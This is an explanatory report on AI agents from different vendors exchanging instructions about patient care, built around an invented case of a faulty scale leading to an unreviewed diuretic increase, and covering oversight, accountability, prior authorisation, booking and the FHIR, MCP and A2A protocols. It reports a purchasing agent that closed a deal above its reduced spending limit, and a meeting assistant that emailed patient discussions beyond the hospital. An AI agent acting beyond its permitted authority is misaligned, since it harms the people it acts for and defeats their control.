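# AI Agents from Different Vendors in Health Care: Trust, Supervision and Accountability

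## What does it mean for AI agents to exchange instructions about a patient?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and can act in other systems, for example by placing an order. Its vendor is the company that makes and maintains it. Its deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, an insurer or a pharmacy. Agents from different vendors can send one another messages, sometimes to request a change to a patient's care, such as a higher dose or a refill.

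### Agents and tools that advise

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, notes that there is no consensus on the definition of an agent. It lists common features instead: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the mechanism as a repeating loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model as new input. A system without that loop is not an agent in the report's sense.

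Medical researchers disagree about what counts as an AI agent. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent if it has any one of four properties: steps whose results shape later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory kept across steps, or coordination among several modules. A language model that answers a medical question once does not qualify. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review article, is stricter and requires an explicit goal together with planning, memory, a choice of actions and adaptation to results. A fixed pipeline in which a model reads a laboratory result and then drafts a letter about it would be an agent under the survey's definition but not under the review's.

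For a patient, the label matters less than the agent's action-space and autonomy, which IMDA treats as separate properties. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach the goal. An agent that is allowed to read a medication list but not change it has a small action-space, even if it is highly autonomous.

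Clinical decision support, the older kind of medical software, gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a particular patient, and the clinician decides. American law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which. One condition, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. That condition assumes that a professional stands between the recommendation and the treatment, but with an agent there may be no such person. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) contrasts advising tools, where a human at least in theory checks the output and takes the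 final action, with agents, which operate on their own while people monitor them.

### An invented patient

In this invented case, an 82-year-old woman with early dementia lives alone, and her daughter helps her with decisions. She also has heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and the body tends to retain fluid, so she takes a diuretic to remove the excess. She weighs herself every morning on a connected scale, because rapid weight gain can be the earliest sign that fluid is building up.

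A patient's faulty scale shows that she has gained 2.5 kg in a week. A home-monitoring agent made by vendor A asks a prescribing agent at her clinic, made by vendor B, to raise her diuretic dose. The prescribing agent issues a new prescription, and a pharmacy agent made by vendor C dispenses it, all without a person seeing any step. She has no excess fluid to lose, so she becomes dehydrated and falls.

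The medical reasoning in the chain is ordinary. A gain of 2.5 kg in one week is the threshold at which British Columbia's *Health Behavior Modifications and Self-monitoring Recommendations* (BCGuidelines.ca, 2023) tells patients to report to a healthcare provider. The American Heart Association's *Self-Check Plan for HF Management* (2024) lists a sudden gain of 5 pounds in a week as a caution sign that may call for a change in medication. In both documents, though, the number goes to a doctor or care team, who can ask how the patient feels and have her weigh herself again. A nursing protocol, HIGN's *Heart Failure*, asks nurses to prevent dehydration as well as fluid overload, and to chart daily weights accurately. A wrong scale reading can make the dose too high or too low.

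### Reports and instructions

The reading from the scale is a report, which only conveys data. The monitoring agent's message to the prescribing agent is an instruction, meaning a message in which one agent asks another to do something. The receiver of a report has to work out what should follow, whereas the sender of an instruction has already done that, and the receiver only has to decide whether to comply. If vendor A's agent had only forwarded the weight, vendor B's agent might still have raised the dose, but the judgement would have been made at the clinic.

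Health-data standards made a similar distinction well before anyone connected AI agents to them. HL7, which develops the widely used FHIR standard for exchanging health records, separates events from requests. An event records something that has been done or observed, such as a weight measurement. A request expresses a wish or intention that something be done, and can be a proposal, a plan or an order.

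HL7's draft guide *Clinical Order Workflows* separates permission from instruction. A request records a provider's authorisation for care, and a separate record, called a task, contains the instruction to carry it out. The recipient can still refuse. For example, a pharmacist may decline to fill a prescription because the drug would be unsafe for that patient, and may propose an alternative.

In the invented case, the prescription is the authorisation and the message telling the pharmacy to fill it is the task. The monitoring agent's request for a higher dose is harder to classify. A monitoring company has no power to prescribe, so the request should count as a proposal until the clinic adopts it. But the prescribing agent may treat it as something close to an order, depending on how vendor B and the clinic have set up that agent. The technical protocols that carry such messages are separate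 from the authority behind them.

### One vendor or several

Several agents often work together inside one product. A supervising agent may hand tasks to specialised ones, or each agent may work from the previous one's output. If a single company built all the agents and a single organisation runs them, the two can test the agents together, read every log and correct any part. Reid and colleagues call it "singular governance" when one organisation controls every agent.

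That reach ends when the agents belong to several organisations, and Reid and colleagues describe what is lost. No participant can test the whole system, because it cannot inspect the other parties' agents or copy them into its own test environment. It can build stand-ins, but these are only as good as its guesses about the real agents. Each organisation keeps its own logs, which do not link up unless the parties have built shared records and a shared way of identifying agents. An organisation also cannot undo an action alone once that action has crossed to another organisation. It needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or a court, all of which move at human speed. Vendor A could discover the fault in the scale an hour after sending its request and still have no power to recall the tablets.

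Words can change meaning at the same boundary. Reid and colleagues give the example of a data field labelled "authorised". A monitoring company might take it to mean that the patient has enrolled in a programme that permits dose changes, while a clinic might take it to mean that a doctor has approved this particular change. Both agents would run normally and report no error.

Agents from different vendors may be run by one organisation or by several. A hospital that buys agents from three vendors and runs them all itself may be able to collect every log and switch any agent off, although it cannot repair a vendor's model. In the invented case, a monitoring company, a clinic and a pharmacy each run an agent from a different vendor. Reid and colleagues expect agents from separate organisations to use the same few commercial models, in which case all three products could share a weakness.

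Some of the difficulty exists even with a single vendor. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, concludes that when interacting agents share a decision, no single actor fully controls or understands the result. The review covers multi-agent systems in general. Using agents from several vendors removes the one party that could inspect every component.

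### Where a person can stand

A person can approve an action before it takes effect (called "human review" here), watch while the agent acts, or audit the action afterwards. Approval is usually called "in the loop" and watching "on the loop", but people use these phrases loosely. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined". Its companion chart, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, adds a "human out of the loop", where the AI decides and acts without human review, though its actions can still be audited. At the most autonomous of IMDA's four levels, the agent needs no approval, but its deployer may audit its actions later. At the intermediate levels, a person approves only the significant or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

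If the woman's clinic required approval, a nurse would see the proposed dose next to the reported weight and accept or refuse it. She might telephone the woman and ask her to weigh herself again. This takes staff time, and a patient who really is retaining fluid has to wait for her medicine.

If the nurse only watches, dose changes go through unless she stops them, so something has to alert her to the ones she should stop. Goodman and Morgan compare her to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. This arrangement relies on escalation, in which an agent passes a case to a person because it is risky or uncertain, so the AI has to recognise which of its cases are difficult. Goodman and Morgan think AI is much worse at that than at passing medical exams. The woman's case would not have looked difficult, because the agents had only a plain number at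 a published threshold.

A pharmacist who audits last month's dose changes might find the faulty scale in time to protect the next patient, but not this one. The three organisations can also choose different kinds of oversight, so that a clinic requires approval for a change that the pharmacy only audits. AMIA would match oversight to the potential for harm and reserve the heaviest regulatory scrutiny for systems that act on patient data without a person intervening.

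### Three questions of trust

Whether one agent should trust another depends on three separate things: whether the sender is who it says it is, whether it is allowed to make the request, and whether what it says is true.

Security engineers call the first of these authentication and the second authorisation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes the two and lists many open questions, including how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. The proposed project would start with agents inside an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

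Authorisation between organisations usually rests on delegated authority, which is permission to perform stated actions on behalf of a named person or organisation. This permission can change while an agent is working. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose owner cut its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasted several days. The agent had checked its authority only at the start, and it closed a deal above the new limit. Similarly, an agent could keep changing a patient's doses automatically after a cardiologist had withdrawn permission.

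Verifying an agent's identity and permissions does not establish whether the content of its message is true. Reid and colleagues point out that a digital signature on a record shows that the signer committed to the record's accuracy, not that the recorded action happened. In the invented case, vendor B's agent could have confirmed that the message came from vendor A's agent and that the clinic allowed that agent to request changes to the diuretic, but the weight would still have been wrong. The pharmacy's agent was in a worse position to catch the error, because it received a genuine prescription from a clinic entitled to issue one, and the prescription may not have included the weight at all. Checking the weight would have required evidence from outside the message, such as a second weighing or a call to the daughter.

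### Accountability, liability and vulnerable people

Accountability is the duty to explain an action and accept its consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) uses a definition that Emanuel and Emanuel wrote for health care, with three components: who can be held accountable, for which activity, and by what procedure. All three are uncertain after the woman's fall. The parties that might be held accountable include the monitoring company, the clinic, the pharmacy, their three vendors and the maker of the scale. It is unclear whether the clinic is accountable for the accuracy of a device in her bathroom, or who could require vendor A to show her family its logs. The agents are not among these parties because, as Reid and colleagues observe, nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable.

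*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) connects this kind of uncertainty to the "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that it is hard to single out one as responsible. The paper warns that unclear handovers between independent organisations create opportunities for scapegoating. Its warning concerns two or three institutions, fewer than half the number in the invented case.

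Liability is narrower than accountability, because it covers only the legal duty to compensate for harm. A clinic might owe the daughter a full account of what happened but owe her mother no money, or an insurer might pay a settlement without explaining anything. The law divides liability among deployers and vendors differently from place to place.

A vulnerable person is someone less able than most to notice, question or withstand an error in their care, because of age, illness, disability, crisis or circumstances. The woman's dementia makes her less likely to notice a changed dose or ask about it. Her age and heart failure make her less able to withstand losing too much fluid. She lives alone, so nobody else sees the new tablets or notices the first morning she is dizzy. Her daughter could have asked the obvious question about the scale, but none of the three agents had messaged her.

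## Where do such exchanges already happen, and how many go unreviewed?

AI systems working for different parties in a patient's care already exchange requests, mostly about paperwork. Hospitals use agents to ask insurers for permission to treat, insurers use AI to help decide, and patients' own assistants have begun to book appointments. Using agents to change a drug dose together, as in the invented woman's case, is still mainly a research aim, for example of the American government's ADVOCATE programme for heart disease. Existing figures each cover only one end of an exchange. Nobody has published a count of exchanges with an agent at both ends, so the share that no person reviews is unknown.

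### Prior authorisation, step by step

Prior authorisation is an insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay. Suppose the woman lives in the United States and belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of the public insurance for older people. Her cardiologist wants an MRI scan of her heart, and the plan requires prior authorisation for such scans.

Her medical record already contains most of the information the plan needs, but the plan has no access to it. Non-clinical staff at hospitals and doctors' offices often prepare the summaries that insurers rely on instead, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Someone has to find the relevant facts and type them into the insurer's website. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) also uses an MRI request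 as its example, and presents this copying between systems as work an agent can take over.

The hospital's agent searches the record for the diagnosis, earlier test results and the cardiologist's reasons. It fills in the insurer's form, attaches the supporting documents, drafts an explanation of why the scan is medically necessary and checks that nothing is missing. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that incomplete or poorly explained requests are a known cause of denials. The agent then files the request, or a staff member reads it first and files it.

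At the insurer, a system extracts the facts and compares them with the coverage rules, which might require a particular diagnosis or a cheaper test first. The system could be a fixed set of rules, a predictive model or an agent. The hospital often cannot tell which it is, because fewer than a quarter of insurers inform providers when they have used AI. The AI tools that vendors sell to insurers often determine whether the patient meets the requirements, and they also write the recommendation and the letters.

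The health plan replies with an approval, a query or a denial. The hospital's agent may be able to answer a query, such as a request for a missing test result, from the record without involving anyone. A medical professional should review a denial before it goes out, since many plans are legally required to arrange such a review.

An approval concerns payment, and the cardiologist still decides whether to scan. The exchange therefore affects care less directly than the one between the woman's monitoring and prescribing agents, where a message led straight to more tablets. But if the same false weight gain has reached her record, the hospital's agent could cite it as evidence that her heart failure is getting worse, and the insurer's system would have no second weighing to compare it with.

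### What the figures measure

MUSC Health, a health system in Charleston, South Carolina, offers the clearest published case of requests that no one at the hospital handles. It uses agents from the company Notable to complete 40% of its prior authorisations without human involvement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*. The agents take about one minute to do work that often took a person about 30. The article calls Mehmet Oz the new head of the agency that runs Medicare, so it probably dates from spring 2025, and the share may have changed since then. At that time Epic and Oracle Health, two large makers of electronic health records, were also building agents for prior authorisation into their products.

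The 40% describes only the hospital's part of the process. A hospital cannot authorise its own requests, so the agents presumably did all of that part and the insurers then decided. Becker's Hospital Review does not report how many of the agents' requests contained errors or how many the insurers refused. The time saved is a good reason to use the agents, but it does not show that they are accurate.

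The main source on insurers' use of AI is a 2024 survey of 93 large health insurers in 16 states by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of American state insurance regulators. Mello and colleagues report that 84% of the insurers used AI for some operational purpose. 37% used it for prior authorisation, 44% for claims adjudication (deciding on payment after treatment) and 56% for utilisation management (the wider process of checking whether care is appropriate).

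Multiplying MUSC's 40% by the insurers' 37% would not show what share of requests machines handle at both ends. The first figure is a share of requests at one health system, while the second is a share of insurers, which may use AI for every request or for very few. An insurer that "uses AI" might only sort incoming documents with it. Mello and colleagues conclude that concrete evidence on how widely insurers use these tools, and how well they work, "remains scarce".

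There is better evidence on how large the unreviewed share could become. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorisation requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. If hospitals let agents file requests and insurers let software approve the clear cases, most requests could be filed and approved without anyone reading them, even if a person still reviewed every denial. Mello and colleagues see benefits in automating clearly allowable approvals, because patients would wait less and insurers' reviewers could concentrate on harder cases. A wrong denial can keep a patient from getting treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, though it can also expose a patient to an unnecessary test.

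### A contest between tools

Mello and colleagues compare insurers' and providers' adoption of AI to an arms race. They reviewed what vendors offer online and found that most products serve one side or the other. A hospital can buy a tool that writes more complete requests, predicts which denials an appeal would overturn and drafts the appeal, while an insurer can buy one that judges requests faster. If hospitals can file requests and appeals at almost no cost, insurers will receive more of them and have more reason to automate their replies.

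A few newer vendors sell to both insurers and providers, and offer standard data formats and a shared framework for decisions. This might end some pointless disputes over missing documents. The same vendor could also test both sides' systems together. But a flaw in the shared framework would affect both the request and the decision.

Mello and colleagues worry mainly that the people who review the AI's work at insurers may lack the time, expertise and incentive to do it well. When an AI tool has selected and summarised the evidence, a reviewer may start with a preconceived idea of the right answer. Insurers may also press reviewers to follow the AI's recommendations closely to cut costs. Mello and colleagues do not measure how common these problems are, but are concerned enough to recommend that insurers attest to using AI only for straightforward approvals. A medical professional would assess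 the more complex requests without an AI-made summary, even if that saves less time.

Hospitals' own review has weaknesses too. In an assessment of AI tools at Stanford Health Care, some of the administrative staff who prepare insurance requests had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and where it fails. Staff who don't know that these tools can invent details are unlikely to check for such errors before filing a request.

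Some errors come from missing data. Software that assesses when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely has information about support at home, Stanford Health Policy reports. If the woman needs rehabilitation after her fall, such a tool could recommend the same discharge date for her, though she lives alone, as for a patient with a husband at home. Errors can also come from training data, because a model that learns from an insurer's past decisions will treat the insurer's wrongful denials as correct.

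Insurers think this criticism is unfair. According to Stanford Health Policy, Mello responds that insurers have not shared the information that would show AI is benefiting their clients. Researchers have no public data to settle the matter.

### The federal deadline

MUSC chose to automate its requests, but many insurers must by law accept requests directly from providers' software by a set deadline. The deadline comes from the Interoperability and Prior Authorization Final Rule, which the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that Oz heads, issued in January 2024. The rule covers Medicare Advantage plans, the public Medicaid and children's insurance programmes, and insurers that sell plans on the federal marketplace. It does not cover employers' plans, and its prior authorisation requirements exclude drugs.

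Since 1 January 2026, the final rule has required most of these insurers to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days. They must also give a specific reason for each denial. The deadline for the electronic interface is generally 1 January 2027. The interface must let a hospital's software check whether a service needs authorisation and which documents the insurer requires, then send the request and receive the answer.

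The rule doesn't require AI at either end, and an ordinary program could do all of this. But once the interface exists, a hospital's agent no longer has to navigate each insurer's website, and the shorter time limits give insurers a reason to automate their side. The woman's MRI request could then travel between her hospital and her plan in seconds, at least if her case is clear.

The rule also requires insurers to publish yearly figures on how many requests they approve and deny and how long decisions take. It does not require them to report how many of those decisions involved AI. Separate federal regulations set some standards for AI in Medicare Advantage authorisations, but Mello and colleagues note that plans are not required to have any process for ensuring that they meet those standards.

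### Agents that click through screens

If an insurer offers only a website, an agent can operate it as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and moving between applications. This is called computer use. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced work on such agents with four companies. Abridge and Ambience make AI software that drafts clinical notes, Cigna Healthcare is an insurer, and CVS Health owns a pharmacy chain and the insurer Aetna. The planned uses include authorisation requests, referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits.

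Landi (2026) reports in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that the four companies are still at the testing stage. But the technology is already on sale, and any health organisation could start using it on the day of the announcement.

*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) describes test results for clinical work that OpenAI published at the same time. Physicians designed simulated tasks like those that fill a doctor's electronic inbox. Reviewers rated 99% of the model's actions clinically safe across 325 tasks, and physicians found its work very or extremely helpful in 93% of 646 assessments. In one task, the agent read the notes on a child's fracture and a log of the child's weight, then drafted ibuprofen dosing instructions for the caregiver.

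A clinician had to approve the draft before it was sent and the agent's note for the child's chart before it was signed. So the 99% rate applies to work that a person would still check. If that rate held in ordinary use, a hospital with 10,000 such actions a week would have about 100 unsafe ones for its clinicians to find. The ibuprofen task, like the woman's diuretic dose, also relies on a recorded weight, and a clinician who approves the draft might have no more reason than the agent to doubt that weight.

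Organisations that use agents for paperwork can choose how much human review to require. They can configure approvals, limit what the agents may access and keep logs for later audit. Two hospitals could use the same product, with one requiring a person to approve each authorisation request and the other requiring no approval. An insurer might not notice the difference, because its website was built for people. Unless the agent identifies itself, the insurer may record the request as the work of the employee whose account the agent used.

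### Patients' own agents

Appointment booking has moved faster than any of this. In the second half of 2026, Zocdoc, an American company that lists doctors and books visits with them, connected its service to other companies' AI. It started booking inside Google's Gemini app in August, according to *Zocdoc and Google Partner to Enable Agentic Booking Inside Gemini* (Pennic, 2026). *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable* (Pennic, 2026) describes a wider scheme that added Amazon Health AI, Yelp and several search engines in September.

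On 28 October, Zocdoc invited AI agents in general to book appointments for patients. Agents must register with the company and obtain the patient's consent before they book or cancel anything, according to *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026). The latest addition, on 3 December, was Meta's assistant Muse, which can book with more than 200,000 providers and check some patients' deductibles, the amount they must pay before their insurance contributes, according to *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse* (Pennic, 2026).

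These bookings are in live use. They are closer to instructions than prior authorisation requests are, because they fill a slot in a doctor's calendar. The patient's consent is a form of human review. There may be no human review at the doctor's office, but that was already true when patients booked online themselves. As far as the published descriptions show, ordinary booking software receives the request, so most of these exchanges have an agent at only one end.

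Zocdoc's founder and chief executive writes in *will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* that traffic from AI agents has doubled roughly every 10 days since early September (Kharraz, 2026). Hughes reports a nearly 30-fold rise since July. The two figures are compatible if almost all the growth came after the summer, as five doublings between early September and late October make a 32-fold increase. Neither figure comes with a starting number, and traffic includes agents that check doctors' calendars without booking anything. Zocdoc also has a commercial reason to publicise the trend, because providers pay it a fee for new patients whether they arrive through its own site or through an agent.

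Health systems that run their own scheduling have to decide how to respond to patients' AI agents. *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Georgia, thinks they can either block these agents or build their own. Blocking may be difficult if an agent uses the public website just as a patient would. If health systems build their own, a patient's agent could negotiate bookings with a hospital's agent.

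A wrong booking is usually easy to undo, but it matters more when choosing the appointment is a medical judgement. If the woman told an assistant that she felt dizzy in the mornings, and it booked a routine visit three weeks away, she would be taking the higher dose until then.

### Tools without formal approval

Some agents come into use without the organisation deciding to deploy or admit them. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials in charge of security and AI strategy in health care, in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. According to *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026), that figure covers organisations where this happens at least sometimes, so it would presumably include a hospital where one department once installed a note-taking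 app.

Imprivata, which produced the survey, sells software that controls which hospital systems people, and now AI agents, can access. It has a stake in the result because people who believe the problem is widespread are more likely to buy such software, though that does not make the 72% false.

In 2024 an AI meeting assistant from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario because it was on a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. No one reviewed the email or had to approve it before it went outside the hospital, though the assistant gave no instructions about anyone's care.

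The same survey found that 28% of health organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, by two consultants at the firm BRG, reports that only 3% of health systems have deployed agentic AI (McHugh and Higley, 2026). "Health organisations" is a broader category than "health systems", but that is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. More likely, people mean different things by "agent". For example, a product that reads a message and drafts a reply might count in one survey but not in the other.

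### Near-total oversight of clinical agents

Interviews with people who build and use medical AI give a much more cautious picture. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, researchers and clinicians in the United States between August and December 2025 for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study led from Stanford University. Nearly all said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One described the systems as "0% autonomous", and another did not know of any that would make a clinical judgement by itself.

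The interviewees said that clinicians have little to gain from letting AI act alone, because they remain legally responsible for the outcome whether or not they follow its advice. Clinicians also want the same input to produce the same output every time, which current models do not guarantee. When one interviewee repeatedly asked a multi-agent system which clinical trials a particular patient could join, it sometimes found four and sometimes none.

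These limits apply even to successful tools. One interviewee described an assistant that helps program deep brain stimulators, implants that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses. It cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Another interviewee doubted that anyone would ever want agents to handle everything from diagnosis to prescription, which the chain in the woman's case comes close to doing.

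Participants in the sample came mostly from academic medical centres, technology companies and research institutions, and many had technical backgrounds. Hospital administrators, insurers' reviewers and billing staff would know most about unreviewed paperwork, but administrators were among the less represented groups, and the list of roles includes neither of the other two. The interviews also ended before Zocdoc opened its platform to agents and before OpenAI announced its tests.

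### Whether the two pictures fit together

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the survey covered whether an IT department had approved a tool before people started using it, while the interviews covered whether a person checks what the tool produces. A doctor may read every line from an app that the IT department doesn't know about. But at MUSC, the health system itself deployed the agents, and they complete requests that no one there reviews.

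The rest mostly fits a division between administrative and clinical work. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues list prior authorisation, billing, scheduling and clinical documentation among the areas where agents already work. One of their interviewees said that start-ups choose such tasks because mistakes do less harm. OpenAI's agents show the same split. In its tests, clinical drafts wait for a signature, while each organisation can configure approvals for other work.

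Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that autonomy is tightly constrained even in administrative tasks, which is hard to reconcile with MUSC's 40%. Their example, however, is an administrative task with a clinical risk. An AI writes a patient's history straight into the permanent record, where a mistake could later affect treatment. That risk may explain why hospitals would guard the record more closely than an insurance form. MUSC may also be unusual, and evidence from one health system cannot show what the others do.

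The division is therefore reasonable given the thin evidence, but less reassuring than the interviewee's remark about start-ups suggests. Prior authorisation looks administrative to the hospital because a badly completed form seems, at worst, to mean filling it in again, but for the patient it can mean a late scan or none. Mello and colleagues describe a process that suffered from delays and wrongful denials before AI arrived. Work that is safe to automate when it only moves documents becomes riskier when the receiving system uses them to make decisions, and the hospital may not know whether it does.

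To count unreviewed exchanges, the hospital would have to record whether a person read each request before it was sent, the insurer would have to record whether a person read it before the reply was sent, and the two would have to match their records. No rule currently requires them to do so. Mello and colleagues want regulators to require insurers to disclose which AI tools they used, how they applied them and with what results, but this would cover only the insurer's side.

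## How does one vendor's agent recognise and instruct another's?

Agents from different vendors can work together if their makers follow the same published standards. FHIR sets the format of health records, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another. Using these standards, an agent can find another company's agent, identify itself and send a request. The standards do not determine whether the sender is allowed to change a patient's dose, or whether the facts behind the request are true.

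### FHIR: a common format for records

FHIR divides a health record into small units called resources, each with a fixed type and named fields. A weight is one resource, with fields for the patient, value, unit and time, and a prescription is another. Any software that supports FHIR can fetch these resources over a network and find the weight in the same field every time.

In 2024, 93% of American hospitals had a FHIR-based interface, according to *Beyond Traditional APIs* (2026), a set of presentations from ASTP/ONC, the federal health IT office. But many still use other methods for much of their data. Although 80% brought data from remote-monitoring products into their record systems, only 32% did so through a standards-based interface. In the invented example, the woman's weight could therefore reach her clinic through a custom connection that vendor A built, with its own field names.

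FHIR also leaves several decisions to the organisations that install it. ASTP/ONC's *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* lists some of them, including which resources an AI system needs, whether it may change the record or only read it, and how to handle consent and audit. An incorrect weight from a broken scale can still fit FHIR's fields, so the format does not reveal the fault.

### MCP: connecting an agent to tools and data

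To read a weight from a medical record, an agent has to use a tool, a program that does one specific job. MCP standardises how agents use tools. An organisation sets up an MCP server, which lists the available tools and describes what each one does and what inputs it needs. Any agent that supports MCP can then use them.

The clinic might give vendor B's agent one tool to read weights, one to read the medication list and one to issue prescriptions, all built on FHIR. ASTP/ONC describes a more cautious arrangement, in which the agent can propose an order but a person has to sign it. MCP works with both arrangements, so the clinic has to choose between them.

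MCP is already common outside health care. Anthropic, which developed the protocol, reports in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that MCP software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as many as earlier in the year. This figure reflects interest among developers rather than the number of agents in use.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) dates from 28 July. Each request now stands alone and carries the protocol version and a list of the features that the agent's software supports. It is recommended, but not required, that the software also give its name, which is self-reported. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out optional rules for firmer checks. An agent presents an access token, a kind of digital pass, and the server has to check that the token is meant for that server. A token for the pharmacy's system should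 therefore not work at the clinic.

### A2A: handing a task to another agent

An agent uses MCP to work with a tool and A2A to delegate work to another agent, which chooses how to do it. Google released A2A in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP.

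A2A assumes that neither side can see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. This lets vendors keep the workings of their products private, but it also prevents the monitoring company from seeing whether vendor B's agent checks the woman's kidney function before it prescribes.

There is little medical research on A2A so far. *Emerging Agent Communication Protocols for Healthcare AI Systems* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies that had built something for health care with MCP or A2A. Ten used MCP or something similar, two combined MCP with A2A, and one used A2A alone. None reported a prospective test with real patients. Haider and colleagues list verifying agents' identities among the critical gaps.

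### The dose request, step by step

Suppose the monitoring company, the clinic and the pharmacy all use A2A. Vendor A's agent first has to find the clinic's prescribing agent. Every A2A agent has an "agent card", a file that usually sits at a standard address on its operator's website. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, its network address and the kinds of credentials it accepts. Skills have no standard meaning, so "adjust heart failure medication" could mean drafting a change for a nurse at one clinic and prescribing it at another.

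An attacker could copy a genuine card and change only the network address, so that requests go to the attacker's computer. A digital signature guards against this, because any change to the card makes the signature invalid, but signing is optional in A2A. Ghumare adds that a valid signature shows only that the card is intact, and the monitoring company still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

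The A2A specification requires the clinic's system to authenticate every request. The monitoring company obtains its credentials from the clinic beforehand, outside A2A, and its agent includes them with each message.

AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, explains in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) why this becomes laborious between organisations. Someone has to register each agent with each partner and manage a secret credential for each registration. A monitoring company with two agents and 300 client clinics would need 600 registrations. A draft internet standard would let an agent identify itself by a web address, where the partner can look up its public key. MCP already recommends this method for partners with no earlier registration.

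Vendor A's agent can now send its request. In simplified form, the message might look like this:

```json
{
  "messageId": "msg-201",
  "parts": [
    {
      "text": "Patient 4471 has gained 2.5 kg in 7 days. Please raise her diuretic from 40 mg to 80 mg a day."
    }
  ]
}
```

The clinic's system replies by opening a task with its own number and state. The state changes from "submitted" to "working" when vendor B's agent starts. Vendor A's agent can check the state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the clinic's system an address to send them to.

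Vendor B's agent meanwhile uses MCP to read the woman's medication list and issue the new prescription. It marks the task "completed" and attaches the result, perhaps a line of text confirming the 80 mg dose. "Completed" means only that the agent has finished its work, not that the dose is right. The prescribing agent then opens a second task with the pharmacy's agent, which wasn't involved in the first task and receives the weight only if the prescribing agent passes it on.

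Vendor B's agent could have rejected the first task, or set its state to "input required" and asked for a second weighing on another scale. A2A allows but does not require either response. Once the task is complete, it cannot be cancelled. If the monitoring company then discovered the fault in the scale and its agent tried to cancel the request, the agent would receive an error message and would have to send a new request to lower the dose again.

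### Whether the sender may change a dose

By now the clinic has good evidence that the request came from the monitoring company, but it must still decide whether the company may request a higher dose. The A2A specification requires the clinic to have some rules about who may do what, but leaves their content to each organisation as "implementation-specific".

Such rules are hard to apply because an A2A message has no field that names the requested action, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. AGNTCY points out that a program that enforces permissions therefore has no named action to check when the message arrives. The clinic could block all messages from the monitoring company, but an ordinary program could not easily allow its weight reports while blocking its dose requests.

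The clinic can apply its rules later, when vendor B's agent uses the prescribing tool, because an MCP request does name the tool. But that request comes from the clinic's own agent, which has permission to prescribe. Unless the clinic's software also records who originally asked, the request would pass the check even if the monitoring company had permission only to report weights.

AGNTCY proposes an extension to A2A in which the sender declares the action it wants, for example "request dose change", in a separate field. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions, since otherwise an agent could gain new ones by declaring them. If a message declared a weight report but its text asked for a higher dose, the receiving agent should refuse the request or ask for authorisation. AGNTCY's own products would benefit from this extension. Nobody had registered an extension of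 this kind when AGNTCY published the proposal in August 2026.

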